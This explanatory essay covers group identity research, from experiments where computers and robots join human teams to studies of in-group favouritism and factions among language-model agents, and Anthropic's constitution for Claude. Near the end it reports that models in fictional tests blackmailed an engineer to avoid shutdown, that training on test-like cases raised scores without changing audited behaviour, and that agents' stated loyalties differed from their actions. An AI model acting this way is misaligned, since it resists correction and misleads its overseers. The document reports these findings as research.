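7. Majorities respond better to a one-group identity and minorities to a dual identity. American studies of what people prefer support this, but the Portuguese experiments point in both directions.

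8. The goodwill lasts and spreads to out-group members who were not there. The best direct evidence is the three-week improvement among Portuguese children. Contact experiments suggest that such spreading is usually weak.

9. A shared identity can overcome hatred or prevent violence. Researchers have hardly tested this, and the study of African football is only suggestive.

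## Experiments in which machines join human groups

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether people would also treat a computer as a member of their team.

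The 56 students worked on a task much like the winter survival problem. They imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked 12 items, including a flashlight and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for survival. Each student then exchanged comments about every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer gave every student the same comments. It also showed its own ranking, which the program had secretly calculated from the student's first ranking so that all the students disagreed with the computer to the same extent.

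The researchers told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and the other half that each of them was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that their evaluation would depend on their own work alone.

The shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, and rated its comments as better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's than the other students did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations based on the published test statistics. The team name had no detectable effect on any measure.

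This fits Gaertner and Dovidio's view that a shared fate helps create a shared identity, and Eckel and Grossman's finding that a team label alone did little. But Nass and colleagues were too confident that the name did not matter. They argued that their sample was large enough because the shared evaluation had clear effects. With about 28 students in each group compared, a difference had to be at least about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the name. The 0.9 may also be an overestimate, as large effects in small experiments often are.

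Nass and colleagues also concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. None of their students worked with a person, so this conclusion depends on a comparison with other researchers' experiments. The students may also have had a practical reason to follow the computer, since they and the computer would receive the same evaluation.

### Robots with a group label

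Later experiments suggest that a group label alone can be enough to make people favor a robot. In *Minimal group*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011) presented NAO, a small humanoid robot, to 45 people as a member of either their in-group or an out-group. Those who shared a group with NAO rated it more positively and saw it as more human-like. They were also more willing to interact with robots in general. The results may differ from those of the Stanford experiment because NAO has a face and a body, which the Stanford computer did not, but both experiments were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

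In *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt then used nationality, a category that already meant something to people. They showed 78 German students identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin, a German name, and came from Germany. The others read that it was called Arman, a Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. Students rated Armin as warmer, better designed and more likely to have a mind than Arman. They also felt closer to Armin and were more willing to live with it.

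In *Robot prejudice*, Jarrett (2012) regretted that the researchers did not measure the students' prejudice towards Turkish people, which would have shown whether unprejudiced students also preferred Armin. Some students may have expected better engineering from a German laboratory. That could explain how they rated the design, but hardly how they rated the robot's warmth. The experiment also had no robot without a nationality, so we can't tell whether the students favoured the German robot or marked down the Turkish one.

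### Who gets the loudest noise

Ratings have no direct consequences, but in an experiment that Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith published in 2017, people had to choose how loud a blast of noise other players would receive. They were competing in a game between teams of people and robots. The robots were less than a foot tall and looked like upside-down cups with eyes. People favoured humans over robots in general, but they gave louder blasts to humans on the other team than to robots on their own.

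In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) repeated the experiment with 81 students at New Mexico State University to see whether the robots' appearance mattered. In each session, the experimenter divided four students into two pairs, added two robots to each pair and gave every student and robot a red or blue armband. In some sessions the robots were NAOs, which greeted the students in English. In the others they were iRobot Creates, which have the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

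The students then went to separate rooms and guessed the prices of items such as couches and watches. They believed that the computer averaged each team's guesses, that the closer team won the round, and that one randomly chosen winner set the noise for all eight players. In fact, each student played alone against simulated players and set the noise four times.

The noise levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a student could use each level only once per round. This prevented students from treating everyone equally. Even a student who used only the eight quietest levels had to give somebody 115 decibels, just below the 120 that a chart on the screen described as the threshold of pain. The experimenter had told the students that robots hear much as humans do and find the blasts about as unpleasant. (No student actually heard anything above 100 decibels.)

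Students again gave softer noise to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team. Team membership had a much larger effect than being human. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for team membership and 0.18 for being human.

Students also rated the players on scales from 1 to 7. The first two columns show how much the students liked each kind of player, and the other two combine all the sessions.

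| Player | Liking, sessions with human-like robots | Liking, sessions with machine-like robots | Feeling like a group | Capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | 6.22 | 6.15 | 5.41 | 5.66 |
| Robot teammate | 5.86 | 5.34 | 4.49 | 3.67 |
| Human opponent | 5.49 | 5.68 | 3.73 | 5.46 |
| Robot opponent | 5.54 | 5.00 | 3.59 | 3.92 |

Across all the sessions, students liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally and thought the robots had much less capacity for pain, pleasure and other feelings, but they still protected the robots. One reason may be that they valued what the robots did for the team. The more useful students thought a robot teammate was, the softer the noise they gave it (r = -0.33). This correlation was slightly stronger than the one between noise level and feeling part of a group with the robot (r = -0.26). Students who spared a useful robot may have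 been looking after the team's equipment as much as being loyal to a fellow member. They may also have been returning a favour, since the simulated players gave softer noise to their own side. But in an earlier experiment with the same game, players favoured their own team before they had heard any noise from others.

Being on the same team as the students raised the robots' standing, but not to the level of human teammates. Students felt 1.68 points more like a group with human teammates than with human opponents. For robots, the difference was about half as large, at 0.90 points.

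The robots' appearance made less difference than Fraune expected. Students spared their robot teammates at the expense of human opponents even when the robots looked like vacuum cleaners. With human-like robots, the gap between how students treated humans and robots was smaller. Students also liked human-like robot teammates slightly better than human opponents, but liked machine-like teammates slightly less than human opponents. These findings about appearance are fragile because most only just reached significance, and Fraune tested eight hypotheses on 12 measures. About five of those 96 tests would be significant by chance if there were no real effects. The effects of team membership and of being human on the noise were far too strong for chance to explain.

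In *Ties That Bind*, Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024) ran the noise game in Japan, again with students in competing teams. The game forces players to choose between their team and the other side, which many real workplaces do not. In a workplace, the people who lose out to a robot would also see it happen, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Schiffer (2023) warn in *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* that they may feel excluded.

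### Does trust come before membership?

In Fraune's experiments, the experimenter chose who was on the team, but people in ordinary teams decide for themselves whether a machine belongs. *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, from a 2025 conference in Hawaii, studied this in 18 teams, each with three people and a social robot. Trust in the group could increase people's trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which made them see it more as a fellow member.

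The common in-group identity model reverses these steps, with shared identity leading to more favourable judgments. Trust and membership may also strengthen each other, and the experiment cannot establish which comes first. Members of a team influence one another, so 18 teams provide much less information than 54 independent people would. The later steps have the same weakness as the mediation analyses of human groups. But if people accept a machine because they already trust it, announcing that it is on the team may have little effect.

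### Robots as the out-group

People can also respond to machines by feeling closer to other people. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, based this prediction directly on the common in-group identity model. Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs but have much in common compared with a robot. Thinking about robots might therefore lead people to recategorize people of other races and religions as part of one human in-group, with machines as the out-group. The researchers call identification with all humans "panhumanism" and tested their prediction in six studies with 3,312 participants.

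The first was a survey of 181 people, in which those more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against immigrants and other groups (correlations from -0.16 to -0.25). This is weak evidence. Before fitting their regression models, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This corrects for people's tendency to give high or low ratings overall, but it also pushes the results in the predicted direction, because someone who answers above their own average about robots must answer below it on something else.

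In the second study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over more human jobs or that this was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking over more jobs were slightly less anxious about other groups and rejected fewer of them as neighbours. Both differences were about 0.22 standard deviations and barely statistically significant.

The third study had a stronger result. Jackson and colleagues asked 599 people how they would feel about members of four out-groups in roles such as their doctor, boss or child's spouse. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other participants did. Part of this difference may come from how people use a scale. Someone who gives a robot son-in-law 10 points may raise their rating of an immigrant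 son-in-law from 60 to 70 to show the difference, without feeling any warmer towards immigrants.

The fourth study is harder to explain that way, because participants divided imaginary money. Each of 729 people acted as treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, whose photographs and job titles they saw. When all the members were human, Black workers received $4.67 less than White workers on average. When some of the members were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was not statistically reliable. These gaps are small compared with an equal share of $100 each.

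To test whether panhumanism explains the effect, Jackson and colleagues asked 583 people to write a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time when they were anxious, or their breakfast. Participants then sorted themselves and 12 other groups into two boxes. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in the box with themselves. People who included more groups were less prejudiced, and the indirect effect was statistically significant, but writing about robots did not reduce prejudice overall. The researchers suspect that the sorting task distracted people from what they had written. It is at least as likely that tolerant people include more groups whatever they write about, in which case including one more group need not make anyone more tolerant. A sixth study, with a simpler measure of panhumanism, again supported the indirect effect.

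These experiments make it plausible that robots can draw people together a little, as the common enemy did at Sherif's 1949 camp. Outside the laboratory, fears about work can counteract this effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how automation has increased competition for jobs and strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants. A worker who has lost a job to a machine may feel closer to humanity in general but still not want to compete with immigrants for the next job.

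The robot studies also suggest that if people feel close to one another because machines are different, treating machines as members of the group might remove some of that closeness. Jackson's fourth study gives one reason to doubt this, because the pay gap still shrank when robots lived and worked beside humans with relatively equal status. Participants could apparently accept robots as members of the community while still noticing that they were different from the human members.

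### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Researchers disagree about whether to call a machine a teammate, even if people readily respond to it as one. Nass himself became a critic, arguing with Victoria Groom in 2007 that robots lack a sense of self and do not form humanlike mental models, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams, as *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) recounts. This doesn't contradict his 1996 experiment. A student may go along with a computer for 50 minutes because the two are evaluated together, and a team may still find over several months that the machine cannot understand what its members need.

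Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the word "teammate" for other reasons. He argues that computers are not people, and that designers who imagine a teammate will imitate human abilities instead of building powerful tools that people control. He also wants responsibility to stay with people. Suppose the client-services office's AI system refunds a customer ten times the amount owed. Staff who think of the system as a colleague may say that it made a mistake, while those who think of it as a tool are more likely to ask who set it up and who should have checked the payment.

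Defenders of the word reply that it helps people and machines work together. Nass and colleagues suggested in 1996 that designers could gain the benefits of teamwork by making users more aware that they depend on the computer, without changing what the computer does. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *More than just a Tool*, recommend presenting delivery robots as peers, with names, voices and displays of emotion such as frustration or gratitude. They expect this to make people trust the robots and help when the robots get stuck.

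Chi and colleagues offer limited evidence of their own. They interviewed twelve employees of the Honda Research Institute who had walked through a virtual city where delivery robots warned people about traffic and picked up litter. Six were open to robots having a social role, but seven thought that robots should specialize in their practical tasks or put those first, and four said that robots should always obey human commands. Chi and colleagues attribute this ambivalence partly to a long habit of describing robots as tools. They did not compare people who heard robots described as peers with people who heard them described as tools, so the interviews cannot show that the description affects people's attitudes. A robot that displays gratitude it does not have is also a good example of what Shneiderman objects to.

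The 1996 experiment is better evidence that the framing changes behaviour, but it supports the critics as much as the defenders. Students who felt they were in a team with the computer thought its comments were better, although everyone read the same ones. They also changed their rankings to be closer to the computer's, which the program had produced by rearranging theirs without regard for what would help anyone survive in a desert. The team framing made students follow the computer more without giving them a better reason to. Whether that would help or harm a team depends on how often its machine is right.

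Describing machines as like people may have another drawback. Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) reports that seeing human-like abilities in an AI system can make people see other people as less human. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments in which participants encountered robots or chatbots with high or low social and emotional abilities, then judged how human the machines and real people were. The first, with 195 participants, tested whether seeing such abilities in a robot was linked to willingness to mistreat human employees. In Jackson's studies, people seemed more alike when robots stood out as different, whereas Kim and McGill's work suggests that people can seem less human when the machine seems similar to them.

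On the present evidence, the critics have the better case against calling a machine a "teammate", though the defenders are right that the word can influence people. None of these experiments tested whether teams perform better when their members call a machine a teammate instead of a tool. Until one does, there is little reason to use the word and accept the resulting confusion about responsibility. An office can tell its staff that their results depend on an AI system without calling the system a member of the team. The statement about dependence is true, and it was the part that had an effect in the 1996 experiment.

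### Machines with no group of their own

The common in-group identity model concerns two groups, but in the experiments with machines only the people began with a group. The Stanford computer had a colour but was not part of a group of computers. Fraune's robots were divided between the teams from the start, and neither pair had a name, a history or any loyalty to the other pair.

These experiments test only half of the model. They show that people can favour a machine on their own team, but they do not show that a shared identity would make a machine treat people better, because the machines made no real choices about how to treat anyone. Fraune's simulated players were programmed to give softer noise to their own side. The students also had no reason to fear that their robot teammates would side with the other team's robots. If they had seen that happen, they might have stopped protecting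 their robot teammates.

The machines also had nothing to give up and no grievances, so the experiments leave out most of what makes a shared identity difficult for people. The experiments cannot show whether a dual identity works better than a one-group identity when one subgroup consists of machines. People might well react badly to an AI system that described itself as a member of both the office and a wider group of AI systems, as the White students at Colgate did when a Black student described a dual identity.

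## Group favouritism in language models

The machines in those experiments made no real choices, but AI systems built on language models can. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing how to continue a text. An agent is a language model that acts, for example by casting votes, sending messages or sharing out points. Researchers can therefore run versions of Tajfel's experiments with agents in place of schoolboys.

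Some of the early evidence came from the text that models write. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginnings of sentences about "we" and "they", and found signs of in-group favouritism across many models. But people tend to write more kindly about "us" than about "them", so a model could produce this pattern just by continuing sentences the way people usually do. We can't tell from this result whether a model would treat an in-group member better when it has something to give.

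### Sharing points in small societies

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) tested this with about 4,400 small societies of agents. (This is not the Chen of Chen and Li's money games.) Most had eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded who gave what to whom and which group everyone belonged to, so each agent finished with a history of about thirty entries.

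Chen then asked each agent for a series of decisions about two candidates, one from each group. The agent made each decision with no memory of its other answers. Favouritism is the points for the in-group candidate minus the points for the out-group candidate, so a split of 7 and 3 counts as 4 points.

Changing one thing at a time let Chen separate the effect of the group's name from the effect of the history. In a hypothetical example, an agent splits the points 5 and 5 when it sees neither labels nor history, 6 and 4 when it sees only the labels, and 8 and 2 when it sees both. Its favouritism, measured as the difference between the two shares, is 0, 2 and 6 points respectively, so the labels add 2 points and the history adds another 4.

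Chen ran the main experiments on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the most important ones on three versions of Anthropic's Claude.

### When giving has a cost

In earlier minimal-group experiments with language models, the agent divided points between two others and could keep none. Chen used this version and a second one in which the agent could also keep points for itself. The table gives the results in points for eight of the eighteen models.

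| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
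| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | -0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect in the costless version. Once giving had a cost, their median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. The history effect grew, reaching about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. In the costless version, many models were already giving nearly everything to the in-group because of the label, so history could add almost nothing.

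Economists found something similar with people, who also showed little favouritism based on a team label alone when it meant giving up their own money. But the label effect fell partly because an agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six left to give. When Chen varied the wording of the task, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points, or 43 per cent of what they gave away. When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep points, its label effect was 62 per cent of what it gave away. The label's influence therefore fell, but proportionally less than the effect measured in points.

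The same arithmetic exaggerates the effect of a history. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history, depending on the model, but less than 3 with one in nearly all the models. Agents that had seen others give points away became more generous, so they had more points to use in favouring their own side. The figures in the last column therefore reflect generosity as well as favouritism.

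It is also unclear what a point is worth to a model. Students in Chen and Li's experiment could spend the money they received, but an agent can do nothing with its points after the experiment. The models clearly behaved differently when they could keep points, but this may be because the prompt then described a different kind of game.

GPT-4.1 mini's history effect also depended on wording, falling from 3.77 points to about zero when Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose. In the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

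### Copying what the group does

The most informative experiments used histories that Chen wrote in advance. In one history each group favoured itself, in another everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side.

A fourth script tested group membership against how individuals had treated the agent. Each group favoured its own members, but the in-group candidate had always given the agent only 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the out-group candidate had given it 8 to 10. In all of these tests, the agent saw the candidates' names but not their groups when making its final decision, so it had to work out each candidate's group from the history. A negative number in the table means that the agent favoured the out-group candidate.

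| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | -5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | -6.44 | -1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | -9.01 | -8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | -6.72 | -7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | -5.44 | -0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | -5.91 | -4.80 |
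| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | -3.23 | -4.02 |

Favouritism fell close to zero when the models saw an even-handed history, and all of them favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. Differences in generosity cannot explain this reversal. Recall of research on minimal groups cannot explain it either, since nothing in that research suggests that people favour the out-group after watching their own group do so.

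Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group and have no fixed loyalty to it. A simpler explanation may be that language models are trained to continue patterns, and thirty lines in which Blue gives to Blue form a clear pattern. An agent might continue it without anything resembling a norm or a group identity. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour, and both imply that what agents see one another do affects their behaviour more than their group labels do.

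In the fourth script, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more weight to the individual's record than to the group's, and the four smallest did the opposite. When Chen showed the labels during this test, some mid-sized models, including GPT-4.1, again slightly favoured the stingy insider. A label can apparently still change a decision in a model that is only moderately good at keeping track of individuals.

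Chen also gave the candidates new names so that the agent could not connect them with the history. When the labels were hidden as well, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. In these societies, the favouritism that remained when only the labels were hidden came from recognizing particular agents. Earlier researchers had taken such favouritism as a sign of a lasting group bias.

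### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies in societies where the agents wrote their own history, but it favoured its own group by 5.61 points after reading a script in which each group favoured itself. Favouritism was 5.0 points when the script showed only what others had done, and 0.2 points when it showed only the model's own supposed past choices.

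Astra therefore seems to have stayed fair in live play because every agent began with an even split and then saw the others splitting evenly too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. A company that tested either model only among copies of itself would find no favouritism, but the model might show it after joining a group whose members already favoured one another.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it barely copied its own group's favouritism when that favouritism was scripted (0.83 points). It did copy generosity towards the other group, and it repaid a generous outsider. Chen suggests that some models have a built-in reluctance to favour their own side. Only one of the eighteen models fits this, and the tests on the Claude models used just eight societies per condition.

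### Changing groups and being betrayed

Chen also gave agents the chance to change groups, which comes closer to the common in-group identity model. These societies had three groups of four agents, one rich and one poor. After ten rounds, each agent was offered a free move to another group and could keep its points. Few accepted. With eight of the OpenAI models no agent moved, and with six others at most 10 per cent did. Agents that stayed in the poor group usually said its members had been good to them.

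Chen then had every agent, whatever it had chosen, read a continuation of the history in which it had joined another group. The agent divided points between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's. On 14 of the 15 models, it favoured the stranger with the new label, by 9.8 points out of 10 on GPT-5.6 Terra. Joining a new group can evidently change which strangers an agent favours.

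Some models, including o3 and GPT-6 Astra, kept rewarding former group members who had treated them well, while others, including Terra, switched entirely to the new group. On a questionnaire, however, Terra mostly answered that it still preferred its old group.

This is only partly a test of recategorization, because the agents moved from one group to another instead of the two groups merging. On 11 of the models, when existing members divided points between an established member and a newcomer, they gave about 9 to the established member and 1 to the newcomer. A common identity is supposed to extend the in-group's favour to new members, but the label alone did not do that here. The newcomer had no record of generosity, and the stronger models' allocations depended on one.

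The agent also largely stopped favouring its own group after members treated it badly. In another continuation, two members of its group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. The agent's stated attachment to the group turned negative with all 15 OpenAI models. With 13 of them, it kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points from then on instead of giving them to either group.

Chen tried three ways of repairing the damage. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured the in-group by 2.3 points if nothing was done, 6.1 if the culprits apologized, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, which makes sense if agents base their behaviour on what the group as a whole appears to accept.

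These experiments also showed that agents' statements about their loyalties can be unreliable. In some societies, another group mistreated the agent's group and a neutral third group was available. No GPT-4.1 agent said that it would leave its own group, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points. A questionnaire about group identity, the main tool in much of the research on people, would have wrongly suggested that these agents would stay.

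### Factions among agents with a common goal

In Chen's experiments, giving points to one agent meant giving fewer to another. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that had no reason to compete, because the whole group succeeded or failed together. The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents, built on up to five families of open-weight models.

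In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few were left. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a short message to two others it chose. The instructions included no reward for supporting an agent's own model family and no directive to form alliances.

The researchers showed some agents everyone's true model family, some shuffled family names, and some no labels. To look for factions, they recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote of an agent that had written to it. A program then sorted the agents into clusters that tended to agree. The researchers scored how well these clusters matched the labels, where a score near 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

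| Labels the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True model families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

The factions met the researchers' statistical criteria in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. They followed the shuffled labels much more closely than the true families, so the agents were not mainly responding to a familiar writing style. The reputations of particular companies did not explain the result either, because colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also produced factions.

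The labels also made the groups less effective. On average, groups with labels took 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. In a third task, the agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Groups with labels chose a correct answer about a tenth less often.

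This suggests that a common goal may not be enough to unite a mixed group. The agents shared a fate, which had made students feel part of a team with a computer in a 1996 study, but they still divided along the labels they could see. The result is closer to that of the old laboratory coat experiment, in which cooperating groups showed more bias when each group wore its own colour.

It is less clear that the agents showed favouritism. An agent voting for one of 25 nearly identical candidates needs some way to choose, and a visible label is an obvious one. If the members of each family vote for one of their own because that is the easiest way to coordinate, the group will split even though no agent prefers its own family. The science questions make this explanation only slightly less likely, since the agents still had to elect a leader. Whatever the cause, the split creates the same problem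 for the people running such a system.

Two features of the games may explain why the results seem to differ from Chen's finding that a bare label does little when giving requires a sacrifice. First, an agent has to vote for somebody, so it gives up nothing directly by voting for its own family. Second, the games lasted up to 20 or 30 rounds. A slight early preference for the same label would appear in the messages that agents received, and it would grow if agents copied their group. Neither team of researchers tested this combined explanation.

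Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents. If the client-services office uses agents from three companies to sort complaints, the program that assigns the work can record which company made each agent, so that staff can trace mistakes, and keep that record hidden from the agents. This seems sensible, since the agents rarely need the information. But the researchers tested only fairly small models, and labels may have less influence on stronger ones, as they did on some of Chen's when those models could use individuals' records instead.

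The agents had a common task and visible subgroups, but the researchers never gave them a name for the group as a whole. The experiments therefore do not show whether a dual identity would have prevented the factions.

### Trusting a similar agent's wrong answer

Group membership can affect what agents believe as well as whom they support. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent played a person with a particular age, job and interests. It first answered a question alone. It then heard from two other agents, one playing a similar person and the other a very different person, and gave a final answer.

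When the agent had been right at first and both of the others gave wrong answers, it was more likely to adopt the wrong answer of the similar character. This tendency grew with the difference in similarity between the two characters. When the researchers removed the character descriptions but left the answers unchanged, the preference almost disappeared. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar character.

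These agents were playing roles, so the results may show the model's prediction of how such a person would behave. People often trust those who resemble them, and an agent that plays a person convincingly might do the same. But whether the bias was the model's own or part of the role, the answers were still wrong and would have misled anyone relying on them. Of the three remedies tested, an instruction to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias most.

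### When the other group is human

The agents described so far dealt only with other agents. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an allocation experiment that compared how agents treated other agents with how they treated a group of people. The researchers put 64 agents into two groups and asked each agent to divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Columns at one end favoured the first recipient, columns at the other end favoured the second, and those in the middle were roughly fair. The three kinds of table differed in how much the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained.

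When both groups consisted of agents, the choices shifted towards the in-group in all three kinds of table. The choices returned to the middle when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. This result depends on the model treating that description as true.

Wang and colleagues think that models learn a bias towards their own group from human writing, and separately learn a norm of treating humans well, which holds the bias back. That is plausible, but the allocation experiment does not test it. Alternatively, a model might recognize a question about fairness to humans and give the answer its developers would approve of. The agents also could not keep any points, and Chen found that this kind of choice exaggerates the effect of labels. A model might be less fair to people when fairness requires it to give something up, such as progress on its own task.

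If the finding holds up, it matters for the common in-group identity model because the agents treated people fairly while regarding them as the other group. A shared identity did not cause this fair treatment, so a developer who wants a model to treat people well may not need to give it a shared identity with them.

None of these experiments gave a model and a person a shared label and then measured whether the model treated that person better than a person without the label. That comparison would matter most for a mixed team. Wang and colleagues always placed people in the out-group, and in the other three sets of experiments, agents worked only with other agents.

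### What Anthropic tells Claude about humans and AI

The labels in these experiments came from a prompt and disappear when the session ends. Developers can also describe a model's relation to people during training, which might have a more lasting effect. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to write training material, including conversations where the document might apply and rankings of possible responses.

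The constitution calls Claude "a genuinely novel kind of entity" that emerged mainly from human experience and may be humanlike in many ways, but is not human. It says Claude need not see itself as a science-fiction robot or a digital person, or assume that its values and character resemble those of other AI systems, even those built in much the same way. In social identity theory's terms, these passages discourage Claude from taking its identity from AI systems as a group, but they do not make it a member of the human group.

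The constitution mostly describes the relationship between humans and AI in terms of shared work and shared benefits. Anthropic hopes that Claude will approach safety research as a "thoughtful, engaged colleague", and thanks several Claude models as colleagues for their comments on drafts. The constitution also presents careful development as a way to reach "mutual flourishing for both AI and humanity". Mutual flourishing is more like one of Sherif's superordinate goals than a one-group identity, because the phrase refers to two parties that both stand to gain.

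The constitution also limits the comparison with a colleague, since Claude differs from a human employee in its rights and freedoms, its compensation and the kind of consent it has given to its role. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight for now, and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Allport thought that contact between groups worked best when they had equal status, but the constitution does not claim that Claude and its overseers are equals. It leaves open what Claude and Anthropic owe each other, and says the relationship between Claude and humanity is still being worked out.

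### Whether such training carries over

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Its research gives reasons for both optimism and doubt about how broadly such training affects a model's behaviour.

In earlier tests, models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of training older Claude models to reduce this misconduct. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misconduct in the fictional tests almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well also helped.

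Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. The model had apparently learned to handle only one kind of scene. A newsletter summary, *How Anthropic aligns its models*, attributes the greater success of the other training to teaching Claude to explain its reasoning instead of only showing it the right behaviour.

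This is the best available evidence that a written account of a model's character can affect what it does in unfamiliar situations. But the misconduct in these tests was serious and fairly easy to recognize. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still give an AI agent 6 points and a person 4, which is a much subtler fault. The researchers also did not test the passages about humans and AI separately, so the benefit could have come entirely from the constitution's statements about honesty or avoiding harm.

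Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that alignment training, which is meant to give models good values and behaviour, often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. Together, the findings make it risky to assume that a model described as a colleague in training will act as one in a job its training didn't cover.

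Chen's results don't establish whether Anthropic's constitution reduces group favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own group, even after seeing the group favour itself. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, copied the favouritism it was shown, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in live play without any training on Anthropic's document. To test the wording's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the constitution's passages on humans and AI and one without, and then have both share points between people and agents at a loss to themselves.

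Researchers testing for group favouritism would also have to observe what the models do rather than rely on their explanations. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could take group membership into account without mentioning it.
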